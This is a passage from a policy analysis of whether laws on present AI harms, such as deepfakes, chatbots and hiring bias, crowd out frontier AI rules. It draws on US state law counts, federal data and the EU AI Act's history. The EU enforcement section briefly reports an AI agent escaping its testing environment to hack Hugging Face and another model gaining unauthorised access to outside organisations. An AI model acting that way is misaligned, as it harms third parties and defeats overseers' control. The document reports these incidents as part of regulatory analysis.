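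In some cases, worries seem to grow together. Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025), in *Beyond the finite pool of worry*, analysed a survey of 2,014 Ukrainians from autumn 2023. Those who said the war had changed their lives completely had 2.35 times the odds of being highly worried about climate-related weather, compared with those whose lives had changed relatively little. *Climate Change Worry before and during the Russo-Ukrainian War* found that fear of climate change rose in 19 EU member states between January and autumn 2022. Neither result proves that war increases worry about the climate, because Europe had an exceptionally hot summer between the two EU surveys and the Ukrainian study has no data from before the invasion. Anxious people may also report more worry of every kind. *Worry About COVID-19 and Other Extreme Events Amongst Educators in Australia* found that educators who worried more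 about one kind of threat tended to worry more about the others, with correlations between 0.30 and 0.52.

Support for a costly policy may fall more easily than worry does. In an experiment in 17 European countries, which Błaszczyk and Dyczek discuss in their review, a reminder of the climate crisis raised support for fuel taxes by 12 percentage points. Most of that gain disappeared when the researchers also mentioned COVID-19 or Russian aggression. A German experiment found that the war did not reduce people's willingness to support climate action, so the evidence is mixed here too. Still, people could plausibly stay just as worried about a problem while giving it lower priority. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* calls this rational prioritisation and distinguishes it from running out of worry.

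How far this applies to AI is uncertain. Climate change had been in the news for decades by 2020, and Evensen and colleagues suggest that it had become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry. AI catastrophes have been a public concern for much less time, so other worries may displace them more easily, as happened with climate change in 2008. But deepfakes and AI-designed pathogens involve the same technology and some of the same companies, so worry probably spreads more easily between them than from COVID-19 to climate change.

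### From public concern to committee time

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who used to make the distraction argument, has since said he was wrong. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes him distinguishing between distraction in individual opinion and among the coalitions that lobby for policy. He thinks the evidence has supported neither, and that the safety and ethics campaigns have often benefited from each other since Biden's executive order, despite their general unwillingness to work together. The post replies that AI ethics has damaged the case for action on existential risk by making "safety" a toxic word in the Trump administration and for many in Congress. It offers no data for this, but a survey of ordinary people's worries would not detect this kind of damage to political goodwill.

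Surveys also don't measure what happens inside institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people see AI, notes that the Zurich experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't show what happens to agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A voter can start worrying about deepfakes and still worry just as much about pandemics, but a committee with twelve hearing days left in the session has to divide those days, and its few expert aides, between the two.

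Growing public concern may worsen the shortage of committee time. If voters become alarmed about both chatbots and pathogens, legislators will introduce more bills on both, but the committee will still have only twelve days. Its chair will have to drop some bills, and will find it harder to drop one if a bereaved parent is waiting to testify for it.

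## Which risks do the AI laws enacted so far address?

The laws a legislature passes show roughly where it spent its time. Most AI laws passed by American states deal with present harms, especially deepfakes, and only three states have a full frontier law. Most federal AI provisions, by contrast, are in defence bills. Organisations that track these laws report totals for 2025 alone ranging from about 20 to 159, depending on what they count.

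### The states

The largest of these counts comes from *State Technology Policy Report 2025*, by Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues at the Center on Technology Policy at New York University (NYU). It found 159 AI laws among the 345 technology laws that states enacted that year. States were moving away from broad rules against algorithmic discrimination, in which automated systems treat people worse because of traits such as race or sex. Legislators introduced dozens of comprehensive bills on the subject in 2025, and all of them failed. Narrower bills on transparency, consumer protection and companion chatbots did better.

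By 1 July 2026 states had enacted another 109 AI laws, slightly fewer than the 121 by the same date in 2025, according to *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026). The number of states with at least one new AI law fell from 39 to 29. Fourteen of the new laws cover companion chatbots, which only California and New York had regulated the year before. Most build on those two states' laws, which require operators to tell users that the chatbot is not human and to address risks such as self-harm. At least six others restrict health insurers' use of AI. This mix may partly reflect President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws, which exempted child safety.

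In 2024 Colorado passed a broad law against one present harm, algorithmic discrimination, but its legislators cut the law back heavily in 2026, before most other states had a similar one.

Frontier AI rules have spread slowly among the states. California and New York enacted theirs in 2025, and by July 2026 only Illinois was about to join them. Illinois has since enacted its law, so the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists three states. Connecticut adopted only one part of the same model, protection for whistleblowers at frontier developers, and left out risk assessments, incident reports and audits.

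NYU's latest count is from July, because it publishes its full-year figures in December. California had enacted no AI law by July. It later passed several on chatbots and on digital replicas, which are AI imitations of real people, according to Jones (2026), *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*, written for a technology trade association. The final total for 2026 will therefore lean further towards present harms than the July figures do.

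### Why the totals differ

MultiState, a company that tracks bills for clients, reached a total close to NYU's but published a more useful breakdown. Its *2025 State of State AI Policy* counts 144 AI laws in 2025, out of 1,208 bills, compared with 99 laws in 2024. Of the 144, 67 restrict deepfakes, 28 place specific duties on private companies that develop or use AI, 22 bind only government bodies, and 27 impose no duties but do things like set up a task force. Because these four groups account for all 144 laws, the deepfake group may include a few laws against other misuses of AI.

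Two of the 28 laws that impose duties on companies are frontier rules: California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. They make up 7% of those 28 laws and about 1.4% of all AI laws enacted that year. Most of the other duties are narrow. An earlier edition of the count, MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), lists 15 laws for businesses that use AI in a particular trade or setting. They include five on health care, three on chatbots, two on sexual deepfakes, two on pricing algorithms, and one that requires food delivery platforms to let customers reach a human.

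Trackers of AI legislation use different definitions and report different totals. MultiState defines AI broadly enough to include self-driving cars, facial recognition and budget items for AI education. The Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit organisation, wanted to know what companies would have to comply with, so its report *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) leaves out bills that update criminal law, deal with elections or mention AI only in passing. Excluding criminal law alone removes many deepfake bills. The report covers 210 bills. By October 2025, governors had signed eleven of them that directly affected the private sector, and nine more awaited their decision. The Transparency Coalition (2025), a campaign group, reported 73 AI laws at the end of that month. For 2024, Built In cites a software trade association's count of 113 laws, while MultiState counted 99.

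The imbalance between present harms and catastrophic risks looks smaller outside criminal law. Legislators introduced similar numbers of bills on chatbots and on frontier or foundation models, which account for 3.8% and 2.9% of the bills that Gluck and colleagues classified. Another 5.4% fall under "AI safety", and government use of AI comes first at 14.6%. These are shares of bills introduced, most of which failed, and they predate the rush of chatbot bills in 2026.

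A tracker's categories can also hide a subject. Epstein Becker Green (2026), a law firm, sorts state AI laws into general consumer laws, health care and employment, and names health care as the busiest field of 2026, whereas NYU names companion chatbots. The firm's three categories presumably suit its clients, but none is a natural place for a frontier law. A researcher who used this tracker to look for crowding out could therefore find it simply because the tracker hadn't counted frontier laws.

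### Congress and the defence bill

The Emerging Technology Observatory, part of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), runs AGORA, the database of AI laws. Its *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* covers 147 items that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025. An item may be a whole law or only a section of one, so the count greatly overstates how much Congress legislated. The National Defense Authorization Acts, the long bills that Congress passes each year to authorise military spending, account for 111 of the items, and the other 36 come from just 19 laws.

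Their subjects have little to do with consumers. One section orders a pilot programme that uses AI to plan aerial refuelling. Another asks for a draft policy on AI tools that intelligence officers can use without writing code. The Emerging Technology Observatory found in the second part of its analysis that security is the most common risk-related concept, followed by reliability and then safety.

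This does not fit well with the theory that AI law follows visible victims, since no victims' families asked for a refuelling programme. The simpler explanation is that Congress passes a defence bill every year, and members can attach AI provisions to it. State legislatures have no defence bill, which may be one reason their AI laws look so different. Having a bill that is certain to pass can matter as much as which risks the public considers serious.

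Congress did not deal with catastrophic risks through these 147 items. More than half of the items on security concern cybersecurity, and one of these provides for an evaluation of products that protect the Defense Department's mobile devices. A few items are more relevant to catastrophic risks, such as a review of ways to defend against AI-enabled biological attacks. Most of the items order studies, fund research or bring people together, and very few place concrete requirements on AI systems.

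In AGORA's vocabulary, a risk-related concept is a characteristic of a system, such as bias or a lack of transparency, and a harm is the damage that results in the world. The Observatory found that about twice as many items address AI "risks" as AI "harms", but this doesn't by itself show a preference for preventing future disasters, because a provision against biased software could count under risk without having anything to do with catastrophe. The period covered ends about a month before Congress passed the Take It Down Act, a law against non-consensual intimate images, including deepfakes. That law would be one item in a count like this one, though it affects far more people than the refuelling programme.

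### Sorting a thousand documents with a language model

The *MIT AI Governance Map*, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AI Risk Initiative, uses a language model to classify more than 1,000 documents from AGORA, including proposals, standards and agency guidance as well as enacted laws. The model scores each document on 24 kinds of risk, from discrimination to AI systems that pursue their own goals. A score of 1 means the document does not mention the risk, 2 means it mentions the risk briefly without specific measures, and 3 means it describes measures in detail, usually over at least a paragraph.

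The documents most often cover security weaknesses in AI systems, "governance failure", systems that are not capable or robust enough, privacy, and transparency. They least often cover the welfare and rights of AI systems, followed by risks from many AI agents interacting, the devaluation of human work, the concentration of power, and environmental harm. The MIT AI Risk Initiative suggests that familiar subjects are covered more often because regulators already have legal concepts for them.

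*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) used the same scores for 684 federal documents, enacted and proposed, from January 2020 to January 2026. The selected results below include the categories closest to present harms and catastrophic risks.

| Kind of risk | Documents that mention it | Documents that describe measures in detail |
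|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 73 |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 | 62 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 |
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 87 | 37 |
| Exposure to toxic content | 38 | 17 |
| AI that pursues its own goals against human ones | 38 | 10 |
| Interactions among many AI agents | 9 | 1 |

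Weapons and mass harm appear in more federal documents than discrimination does, and in nearly three times as many as toxic content, the category that includes chatbots giving harmful advice. So the federal government has addressed large-scale dangers as well as consumer harms, at least on paper. But the weapons category is broad enough to include cheaper malware and autonomous weapons, and much of what it covers falls well short of a catastrophe. Loss of control gets much less attention than misuse, and the documents that mention it less often describe any measures.

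Hung and colleagues also had 272 experts' ratings of how vulnerable different parts of the economy are to each risk. Federal attention didn't match those ratings well. Experts considered finance extremely vulnerable to 17 of the 24 risks, yet fewer than 30% of the documents on any broad group of risks mention finance. General banking law may cover some of the gap, since AGORA leaves out laws that don't address AI directly. A similar explanation is less plausible for the lack of attention to interactions among AI agents, because no older body of law covers them. Hung and colleagues think that risks with an established regulatory template get more attention. If they are right, new catastrophic risks would be neglected even in a country without deepfake laws.

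These scores may be unreliable. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* describes the pilot, in which the researchers compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents and chose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Six documents is a very small sample for choosing a model to classify a thousand, and a fuller validation study is still under way. The researchers also found that the model tends to score a document as covering a risk when the document merely uses the language of governance. In an earlier version of the map, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, they warned that the model's handling of "governance failure" was too poor to rely on that category's high rank.

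Errors of this kind matter most for rare subjects. Twenty false mentions would barely change the count of 332 documents on security weaknesses, but they would triple the count of nine on interacting agents. The broad ranking is probably right, but small differences, such as the one between dangerous capabilities and weapons, are unreliable.

### Averages and the rest of the world

In *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, Franklin (2026) tried to measure strength as well as coverage by scoring 21 laws, declarations and company policies against 29 kinds of risk. Scores range from 0 for a risk the document does not address to 3 for one with both provisions and a way to enforce them. The average score is 0.64, and Franklin concludes that enforcement hardly exists.

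The average is a poor summary, though. A law that deals with engineered pandemics as strictly as possible and with nothing else scores 3 on one risk and 0 on the other 28, for an average of 0.10. A declaration that mentions all 29 risks but requires nothing averages 1.0. Most good laws are narrow, so we should expect a low average even from a country that governs AI well. The separate scores are more informative because they show whether any document deals firmly with a given risk.

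*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) examines individual provisions and their legal force outside the United States and China. Only 22% of the provisions it identifies are in binding law. Prohibitions cover uses of AI systems nearly four times as often as the systems' capabilities, so enforcement usually has to wait for harm. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions legally requires model developers to evaluate their models.

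These governments have a reason to prefer use-based rules, since none of them hosts a frontier developer. They can regulate a local bank that uses a chatbot much more easily than a company in San Francisco that trains one. Their shortage of frontier rules is therefore weak evidence on whether a focus on present harms crowded such rules out.

### What a count leaves out

The counts described so far give every law or document equal weight unless someone scores its strength separately. In MultiState's figures for 2025, deepfake laws outnumber frontier laws by 67 to 2. If one frontier law does more good than 34 deepfake laws, that year's two frontier laws did more good than all the deepfake laws combined. The difference could be that large, because some of the deepfake laws only amend a definition or raise a penalty, while SB 53 applies to several of the most powerful AI companies in the world.

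The numbers also differ because of geography. A state's criminal law on deepfakes mostly protects people in that state, so covering the whole country takes about fifty such laws or one federal law. Most of the leading American developers have their headquarters in California, and a single law there can change how they handle models that people use everywhere. Nebraska legislators who want to protect residents from deepfakes have to pass their own law, but if they want frontier developers to publish safety plans, California's law already achieves much of that. We should therefore expect many more deepfake laws than frontier laws even if legislators cared equally about both.

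A count also can't show what would have happened otherwise. Between 2024 and 2025, MultiState's total rose from 99 to 144, while the number of frontier laws rose from none to two. This looks like the groundwork effect, but an outside event may have increased both numbers. Brennen and colleagues think the Trump administration's push for a moratorium on state AI laws helped prompt several attempts at strong regulation in Democratic states, including the RAISE Act.

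### A better test

Researchers could test for crowding out by comparing similar states. If it occurs, states that have passed more laws on present harms should be less likely to pass a frontier law afterwards. The groundwork effect would make them more likely to pass one.

The first step would be to read every state AI law and record which risks it addresses and how strong it is. A simple scale would be enough, with 0 for a task force, 1 for a duty to disclose something, 2 for a duty to change a product or practice, and 3 for a duty backed by outside audits or serious penalties. Two people should code each law separately, without knowing which states later passed frontier laws. They should also define present harms and catastrophic risks the same way for the whole period, since automated hacking has moved from one category to the other within a few years. Deepfake laws need a separate score,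 because a law that passes quickly and unanimously can't have taken up much committee time.

The next task is to put the laws in order. For each state and year, the researcher adds up the strength of all the present-harm laws from earlier years. Call this total H. Laws passed in the same year should stay out of it, because otherwise nobody could tell which came first. A standard statistical model then relates H to the odds that the state passes a frontier law in that year:

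log(odds of a frontier law) = a + b × H + c × party control + d × log(population) + e × AI bills introduced

The constant a should vary by year to account for national events such as the moratorium fight. The equation includes party control and population because they may affect both kinds of law. The number of AI bills introduced is a rough measure of a state's interest in regulating AI, which differs from its success in passing laws. In 2025, New York introduced the most AI bills but Texas passed the most, according to Brookings' *How different states are approaching AI*.

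The answer then depends on b. If b were −0.1, each extra point of present-harm law would cut the odds of a frontier law by about 10%, and ten extra points would cut them by 63%, which would be strong evidence of crowding out. A positive b would support the groundwork effect, unless the states with many present-harm laws were keener on regulation in ways that the number of bills doesn't measure.

At first sight, the existing data support the groundwork effect. MultiState counted major state actions on AI, including regulations and executive orders, up to the end of 2025. California had the most with 38, followed by Texas with 16, Illinois and New York with 15 each, and Utah with 14. Three of these five states now have frontier laws, and no other state does. If three of the fifty states were picked at random, the probability that all three would be among these five is about 1 in 2,000.

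Population and party control are a more serious alternative explanation than chance. California, New York and Illinois are also the three most populous states in which Democrats hold the governorship and both chambers of the legislature. Population and party control therefore predict every frontier law so far, which leaves no variation from which to estimate b. With only three frontier laws, more careful coding can't fix this version of the test. Party matters much less for AI laws in general. By July 2026, 69% of the states under full Democratic control had passed one that year, compared with 61% of those under full Republican control.

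Researchers could learn more by studying how far frontier bills advance, since many more states have considered such bills than have passed them. They could record whether each bill got a hearing, left its committee, reached a vote or lost some provisions. Connecticut would be a good case to study closely. Committee records and interviews might show whether its legislators dropped the risk assessments and audits for lack of time, because companies objected, or because they never much wanted them. These cuts would count as crowding out of the committee calendar only if other AI bills had caused the lack of time.

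Researchers could also compare states where a chatbot bill narrowly passed with states where one narrowly failed. Legislators introduced more than 100 chatbot bills in 2026 and enacted 14, and some of the rest probably failed by a few votes or because a session ended. The two groups of states should otherwise be similar, including in their enthusiasm for regulation. Researchers could record their predictions now and then follow frontier AI bills in both groups through 2027 and 2028.

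Session length may provide the best test of whether present-harm bills take legislators' time from frontier bills. Brennen and colleagues point out that North Carolina and Oregon have shorter sessions in even-numbered years. If the claim is right, the effect should be larger in a state's short sessions than in its long ones, and a state's population and party control hardly change from one session to the next. But even-numbered years are also election years, when legislators may avoid difficult bills for other reasons. Comparing election years with other years in states whose sessions are always the same length would show how much of any difference comes from the election.

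## How did Europe's use-based AI law come to cover general-purpose models?

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act in April 2021 as a law about present harms, with rules on particular uses of AI. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments of the member states, spent more than two years changing it. The version they agreed on in December 2023 also regulates the most capable models, whatever people use them for. Because legislators added this frontier rule while they were still working on a law about present harms, the Act's history shows more about crowding out than a count of laws can.

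### A law about uses

The Commission sorted uses of AI into four tiers. It proposed to ban a few, such as social scoring, in which people are treated worse because of ratings of their behaviour. High-risk uses would be legal but tightly regulated. Chatbots would face only minimal transparency duties, mainly telling users they were talking to a machine. All other uses would face no new duties.

The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide to the law, lists software that sorts CVs as high-risk because a biased program can keep people from getting jobs. Under the Commission's proposal for the law, before selling such software, a company would have to manage its risks, check the quality of its training data, document how it worked and make human oversight possible. The company would then have to show that it had done all this in a conformity assessment, a procedure that the Commission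 adapted from EU product safety law, as *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) explains. A spam filter's mistake might only make someone miss an email, and a company selling one would have to do none of this, according to eucrim's *Commission Proposes Artificial Intelligence Act*, even if the filter used the same kind of machine learning.

This system depends on knowing a product's intended purpose, the use its provider designed it for. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) point out in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that a model like the one behind ChatGPT fits none of the tiers because it has thousands of possible uses. Suppose a developer sells access to such a model, and one customer turns it into a CV sorter while another turns it into a spam filter. The developer has no high-risk duties because it didn't specifically intend either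 use. The customer with the CV sorter does have those duties, and must answer for training data it has never seen and cannot change. Nobody has to check whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, because no customer will declare that as the intended purpose.

The proposal let the Commission add new uses to the high-risk list without a new law. But a general-purpose model is not a use, so the Commission could not have brought such models under the law this way.

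### From exemption to regulation

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic AI risk, was among those who raised the problem in a public consultation as early as August 2021, according to Uuk's *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (2026). Uuk works for the institute and helped to shape the eventual rules, so he has an interest in presenting them favourably.

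The Council's first response was a partial redraft of the Act, which Slovenia circulated in November 2021 while it held the Council's rotating presidency. The redraft, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), proposed a new article explicitly exempting general-purpose systems, whose sale or use "should not trigger any of the requirements" of the Act. The duties would presumably have fallen on whoever turned such a system into a hiring tool or another regulated product. Uuk describes the redraft as an early hint that general-purpose AI might need its own treatment.

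France took over the presidency in 2022 and took the opposite approach, proposing separate rules for general-purpose AI. In December 2022 the Council unanimously adopted its negotiating position (*Taxonomy to Regulation*, 2024). Some of the high-risk requirements would also apply to general-purpose systems that customers might put to high-risk uses, and the Commission would work out the details later.

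OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, six days before the Council adopted its position. Twenty-seven governments can hardly have negotiated the text in six days, so ChatGPT's release does not explain the text's contents. By January 2023 an estimated 100 million people were using the chatbot each month.

ChatGPT had much more influence on Parliament. Gstrein and colleagues call Parliament's position of 14 June 2023 the first draft to take full account of general-purpose AI. That draft created separate duties for foundation models, the large models on which other companies build their products. Kai Zenner, an adviser to one of the members involved, said Parliament wanted to deal with problems such as language bias early in a model's development, however the model was eventually used.

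The rules for general-purpose models nearly failed in the final negotiations. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper against binding rules for foundation models. They argued that the risks come from applications of AI rather than the technology itself, and proposed that developers regulate themselves through codes of conduct, at first without penalties. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany were young companies trying to compete with American developers. Parliament refused to drop the rules, and the negotiators reached a compromise on 8 December after a 36-hour session. Parliament approved the Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, and it entered into force on 1 August.

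### What developers now have to do

The Act requires providers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation, give information to the companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence have only the last two duties, unless the model poses a systemic risk.

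Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, try to make them misbehave, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and hacking. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it, which is a tenth of California's threshold. Negotiators added this threshold late in 2023, and Parliament's June text had nothing like it. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The Commission can also change the threshold, whereas California's legislature would have to pass a new law to change its own.

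Systemic risk is broader than catastrophic risk. It covers cybersecurity, loss of control, the manipulation of users and dangers to people's basic rights, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Only some of these could cause damage on the scale that California's definition of catastrophic risk requires.

The details are in a Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025 and drafted with nearly a thousand stakeholders. The Code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Unlike under the proposal from France, Germany and Italy, a company that refuses to sign still has the legal duties and must show in some other way that it meets them. More than twenty companies have signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, but Meta declined. Elon Musk's company xAI signed the chapter on safety and security, which covers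 systemic risk, but not those on transparency and copyright. The division into chapters may have avoided a small case of crowding out through lost goodwill, since xAI might have refused to sign anything if the Code had been all or nothing.

The Act also gave the EU a central regulator. The 2021 proposal provided only for a board to coordinate national authorities. The final law makes the Commission's AI Office, founded in 2024, the sole enforcer of the rules for general-purpose models. In June 2026, 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. A panel of 60 independent experts advises the office and can alert it to systemic risks.

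### The first months of enforcement

The general-purpose rules have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, require safety measures, take a model off the market and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on sale before August 2025 into compliance. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when these powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

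The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Some went to developers of the most advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission wanted to know how these companies stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor a model after its release. In the same week, the office asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

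An office with a few dozen safety staff could easily let copyright work delay its work on larger dangers. The August requests show no sign of this, since both sets went out together. The office's choice of which inadequate answers to pursue first will be a better test.

Two incidents that summer made the security questions more urgent. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 11 September a Commission spokesman told AI companies to "get their house in order" and said that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). On 9 October the 60 experts held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, according to the European Commission's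 *AI Scientific Panel*.

Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests. All known uses of the new powers have been requests for information. The Commission has talked about recalls but has not announced one.

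Withdrawals and recalls are standard tools of product safety law. The 2021 redraft already let national authorities order a company to withdraw or recall a dangerous AI system, such as a faulty hiring tool. The Commission can now order the same for a frontier model, so the rules for present harms laid modest groundwork for regulating catastrophic risks.

Legislators started with rules for present harms in high-risk uses such as hiring, and added the rules for general-purpose models last. The AI Office is already enforcing the general-purpose rules, but the EU has postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027 at the earliest.

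### Late repair or open file?

Critics of the Act take this history as proof that a law about narrow uses will miss the main development in AI. They say legislators focused on hiring tools and credit scores until ChatGPT's popularity forced them to add rules late. If they are right, the drafts from before ChatGPT should contain little about general-purpose models, and the later rules should look like an addition to a finished design. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) supports this account, describing policymakers as caught "off-guard" by ChatGPT and then setting up a parallel track for general-purpose AI beside the original tiers.

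Uuk takes the more favourable view that the unfinished bill was an advantage, because legislators could amend it sooner than they could have passed a new law. If so, we would expect work on covering general-purpose models to have begun before ChatGPT, and Europe to have got its rules earlier than if it had started again.

The dates from 2021 and 2022 count against the simplest version of the critics' story, but the full timeline supports the critics on catastrophic risk. Outsiders had pointed out the gap 15 months before ChatGPT appeared, and the Council had agreed on some duties for general-purpose systems by the time ChatGPT became famous. However, the Council's first response was to exempt these systems, and even its December 2022 text applied to them only if customers might put them to a high-risk use. That text would have missed a model whose main danger was help with weapons. Duties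 that depend on the model itself came in June 2023, and the systemic-risk threshold came later.

The dates support Uuk on speed. Negotiators agreed on the general-purpose rules about a year after ChatGPT's release. The Act took 39 months from proposal to entry into force. If the Commission had proposed a separate law the day ChatGPT came out, the same pace would have brought it into force in March 2026 instead of August 2024. With the same two-year wait for enforcement powers, the Commission could not have fined anyone until 2028.

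This comparison probably exaggerates the advantage, because a short law on a few large developers should take less time than a long one on the whole economy. The EU can also amend the finished Act quickly. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a law to postpone the high-risk rules, and it was in place by the following summer. However, delaying duties is easier than imposing them, since few companies lobby against a delay. While that bill was being negotiated, legislators also added a ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. So a bill already under negotiation can help legislators address a present harm, just as one helped them address frontier models.

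Even with this head start, the EU could not enforce its rules until 44 months after ChatGPT's release. A developer can release several generations of models in that time.

The Act's coverage of general-purpose models also depended on luck. If the EU had passed the Slovenian text in early 2022, the law would have expressly exempted developers of general-purpose systems from its requirements. If ChatGPT had appeared two years later, the Act would already have been in force, probably with only the weaker duties from the Council's 2022 text. Because the EU legislates slowly, which its critics often complain about, the bill could still be amended when ChatGPT appeared. A state legislature that passes a deepfake bill in one session will rarely have such a chance to revise it before passage, although it can return to the subject the next year.

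So the European case supports a limited version of the groundwork effect. The law on present harms provided a bill that was already in progress when politicians became interested in the larger risks, but it did not lead its drafters to those risks and for a time nearly excluded them. There is also little sign that work on the present-harm rules left too little time for rules on the larger risks. In autumn 2021 the Council's working party had so much to do that the presidency could not redraft Articles 8 to 22 in time, yet it still dealt with general-purpose AI, though it lacked the will to regulate such systems.

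### Should the law target uses or models?

Many people still think the original, use-based approach was right. During negotiations on the bill, industry groups called for the EU to exclude general-purpose AI from it entirely, in an appeal that *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (2023) cites. A company's interest in avoiding regulation doesn't make its argument wrong, and the case for use-based rules is serious.

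The same model can write a birthday poem or reject a job applicant, and only the employer knows enough about the job to judge whether the rejection is fair. If the developer passes on the cost of its legal duties, every customer pays more, including those who do nothing risky. Rules about uses can also outlast a technology. A ban on biased hiring applies to both a simple scoring program from 2010 and a language model from 2026, whereas a compute threshold may miss a small model that reasons well.

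Use-based laws also need technical definitions. The 2021 proposal used a list of programming techniques to define AI, and within seven months the Council was rewriting the definition to exclude traditional software. The definition has to cover many more products than a frontier rule does, so mistakes in it affect more companies.

The main argument for model-based rules is that there are some problems only the developer can fix. A developer can test a model once for a bias or a dangerous ability and then retrain it, whereas every customer would have to repeat the test and none could retrain the model. This argument applies to discrimination as well as to biological weapons. Parliament could therefore support rules on models out of concern for fundamental rights, and in this case that concern about present harms helped produce a rule on frontier models.

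For most present harms, rules on uses and rules on models work well together. An employer can be held responsible for how it uses a hiring tool, and a developer for the model inside it. Use-based rules are poorly suited to catastrophic risks. The agent that hacked Hugging Face, for example, was still in testing, so it had no customer and no intended purpose as the 2021 proposal defined the term.

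The Act's model-based rules may not cover that case either. Constantin reports that lawyers dispute whether these rules apply to testing, because the Act exempts research. The Slovenian redraft of 2021, which would have exempted general-purpose AI, also stated that the Act should not apply to systems used only for research and development. Such an exemption makes sense for a hiring tool, which can't reject applicants until an employer uses it, but much less for an agent that can attack other companies from inside a laboratory.

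When legislators added rules for frontier models, they kept the product-safety assumption that danger begins when a company puts something on the market. This is the best evidence in the Act's history for the claim that definitions written for present harms can leave larger dangers outside the law. The company-based rules that Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer could cover testing without that assumption.

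The lawyers' objection may still fail. OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack under the Act, according to Euractiv, although a company might do that out of caution. The Commission is already asking developers whether they run their models in environments the models cannot escape.

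## Has the backlash against the cost of AI rules weakened frontier rules?

A rule on hiring software applies to every bank, hospital and supermarket that uses such software, so many more organizations oppose an expensive one than oppose a frontier rule. These organizations could ask only for a cheaper hiring rule, but a company that operates in thirty states may prefer Congress to override state AI laws in general, including frontier rules that cost it nothing.

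A backlash against the cost of AI rules could weaken frontier rules if companies push for relief and legislators pass a version broad enough to cover frontier rules. But companies may accept a cheaper version of the original rule, legislators may write the relief narrowly, or the relief may fail to pass. Since 2024, Colorado, Congress and the European Union have each gone through some of the steps between backlash and weaker frontier rules.

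### Colorado's law on biased decisions

Colorado's SB 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, covered AI systems that played a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and health care. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), developers and the companies using their systems had to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable algorithmic discrimination. For example, a large landlord that screened tenants with a program would have had to write a risk management policy, assess the program's impact, review the program every year, tell applicants about it, let them correct wrong data and let rejected applicants appeal. A landlord that did all this would be presumed to have taken reasonable care. The duties were to start in February 2026, and each violation could cost up to $20,000.

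The Colorado Technology Association, which represents more than 300 companies, objected that the law's definition of AI could describe all software. The association also expected people to appeal any decision they disliked, since they could not know whether discrimination had caused it (The Colorado Sun, 2024). But Workday, which sells human resources software, congratulated Polis on the law. Polis himself wrote to legislators that a patchwork of state rules could hold back innovation.

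Estimates of the cost varied widely. Colorado's budget director put the state government's costs at $2.5 million to $5 million a year, according to Taft's *Colorado Gives Businesses Breathing Room Before AI Act Takes Effect*. The most widely quoted figure for the whole economy came from the Common Sense Institute (2025), a Colorado research group, which predicted that about 40,000 jobs would be lost in 2030 across six industries, including finance and health care. Its economic model assumed that the law would raise these industries' production costs by 1%, but the institute had not measured what compliance would cost them. When it modelled only the extra work for human resources departments, it predicted a loss of 1,480 jobs.

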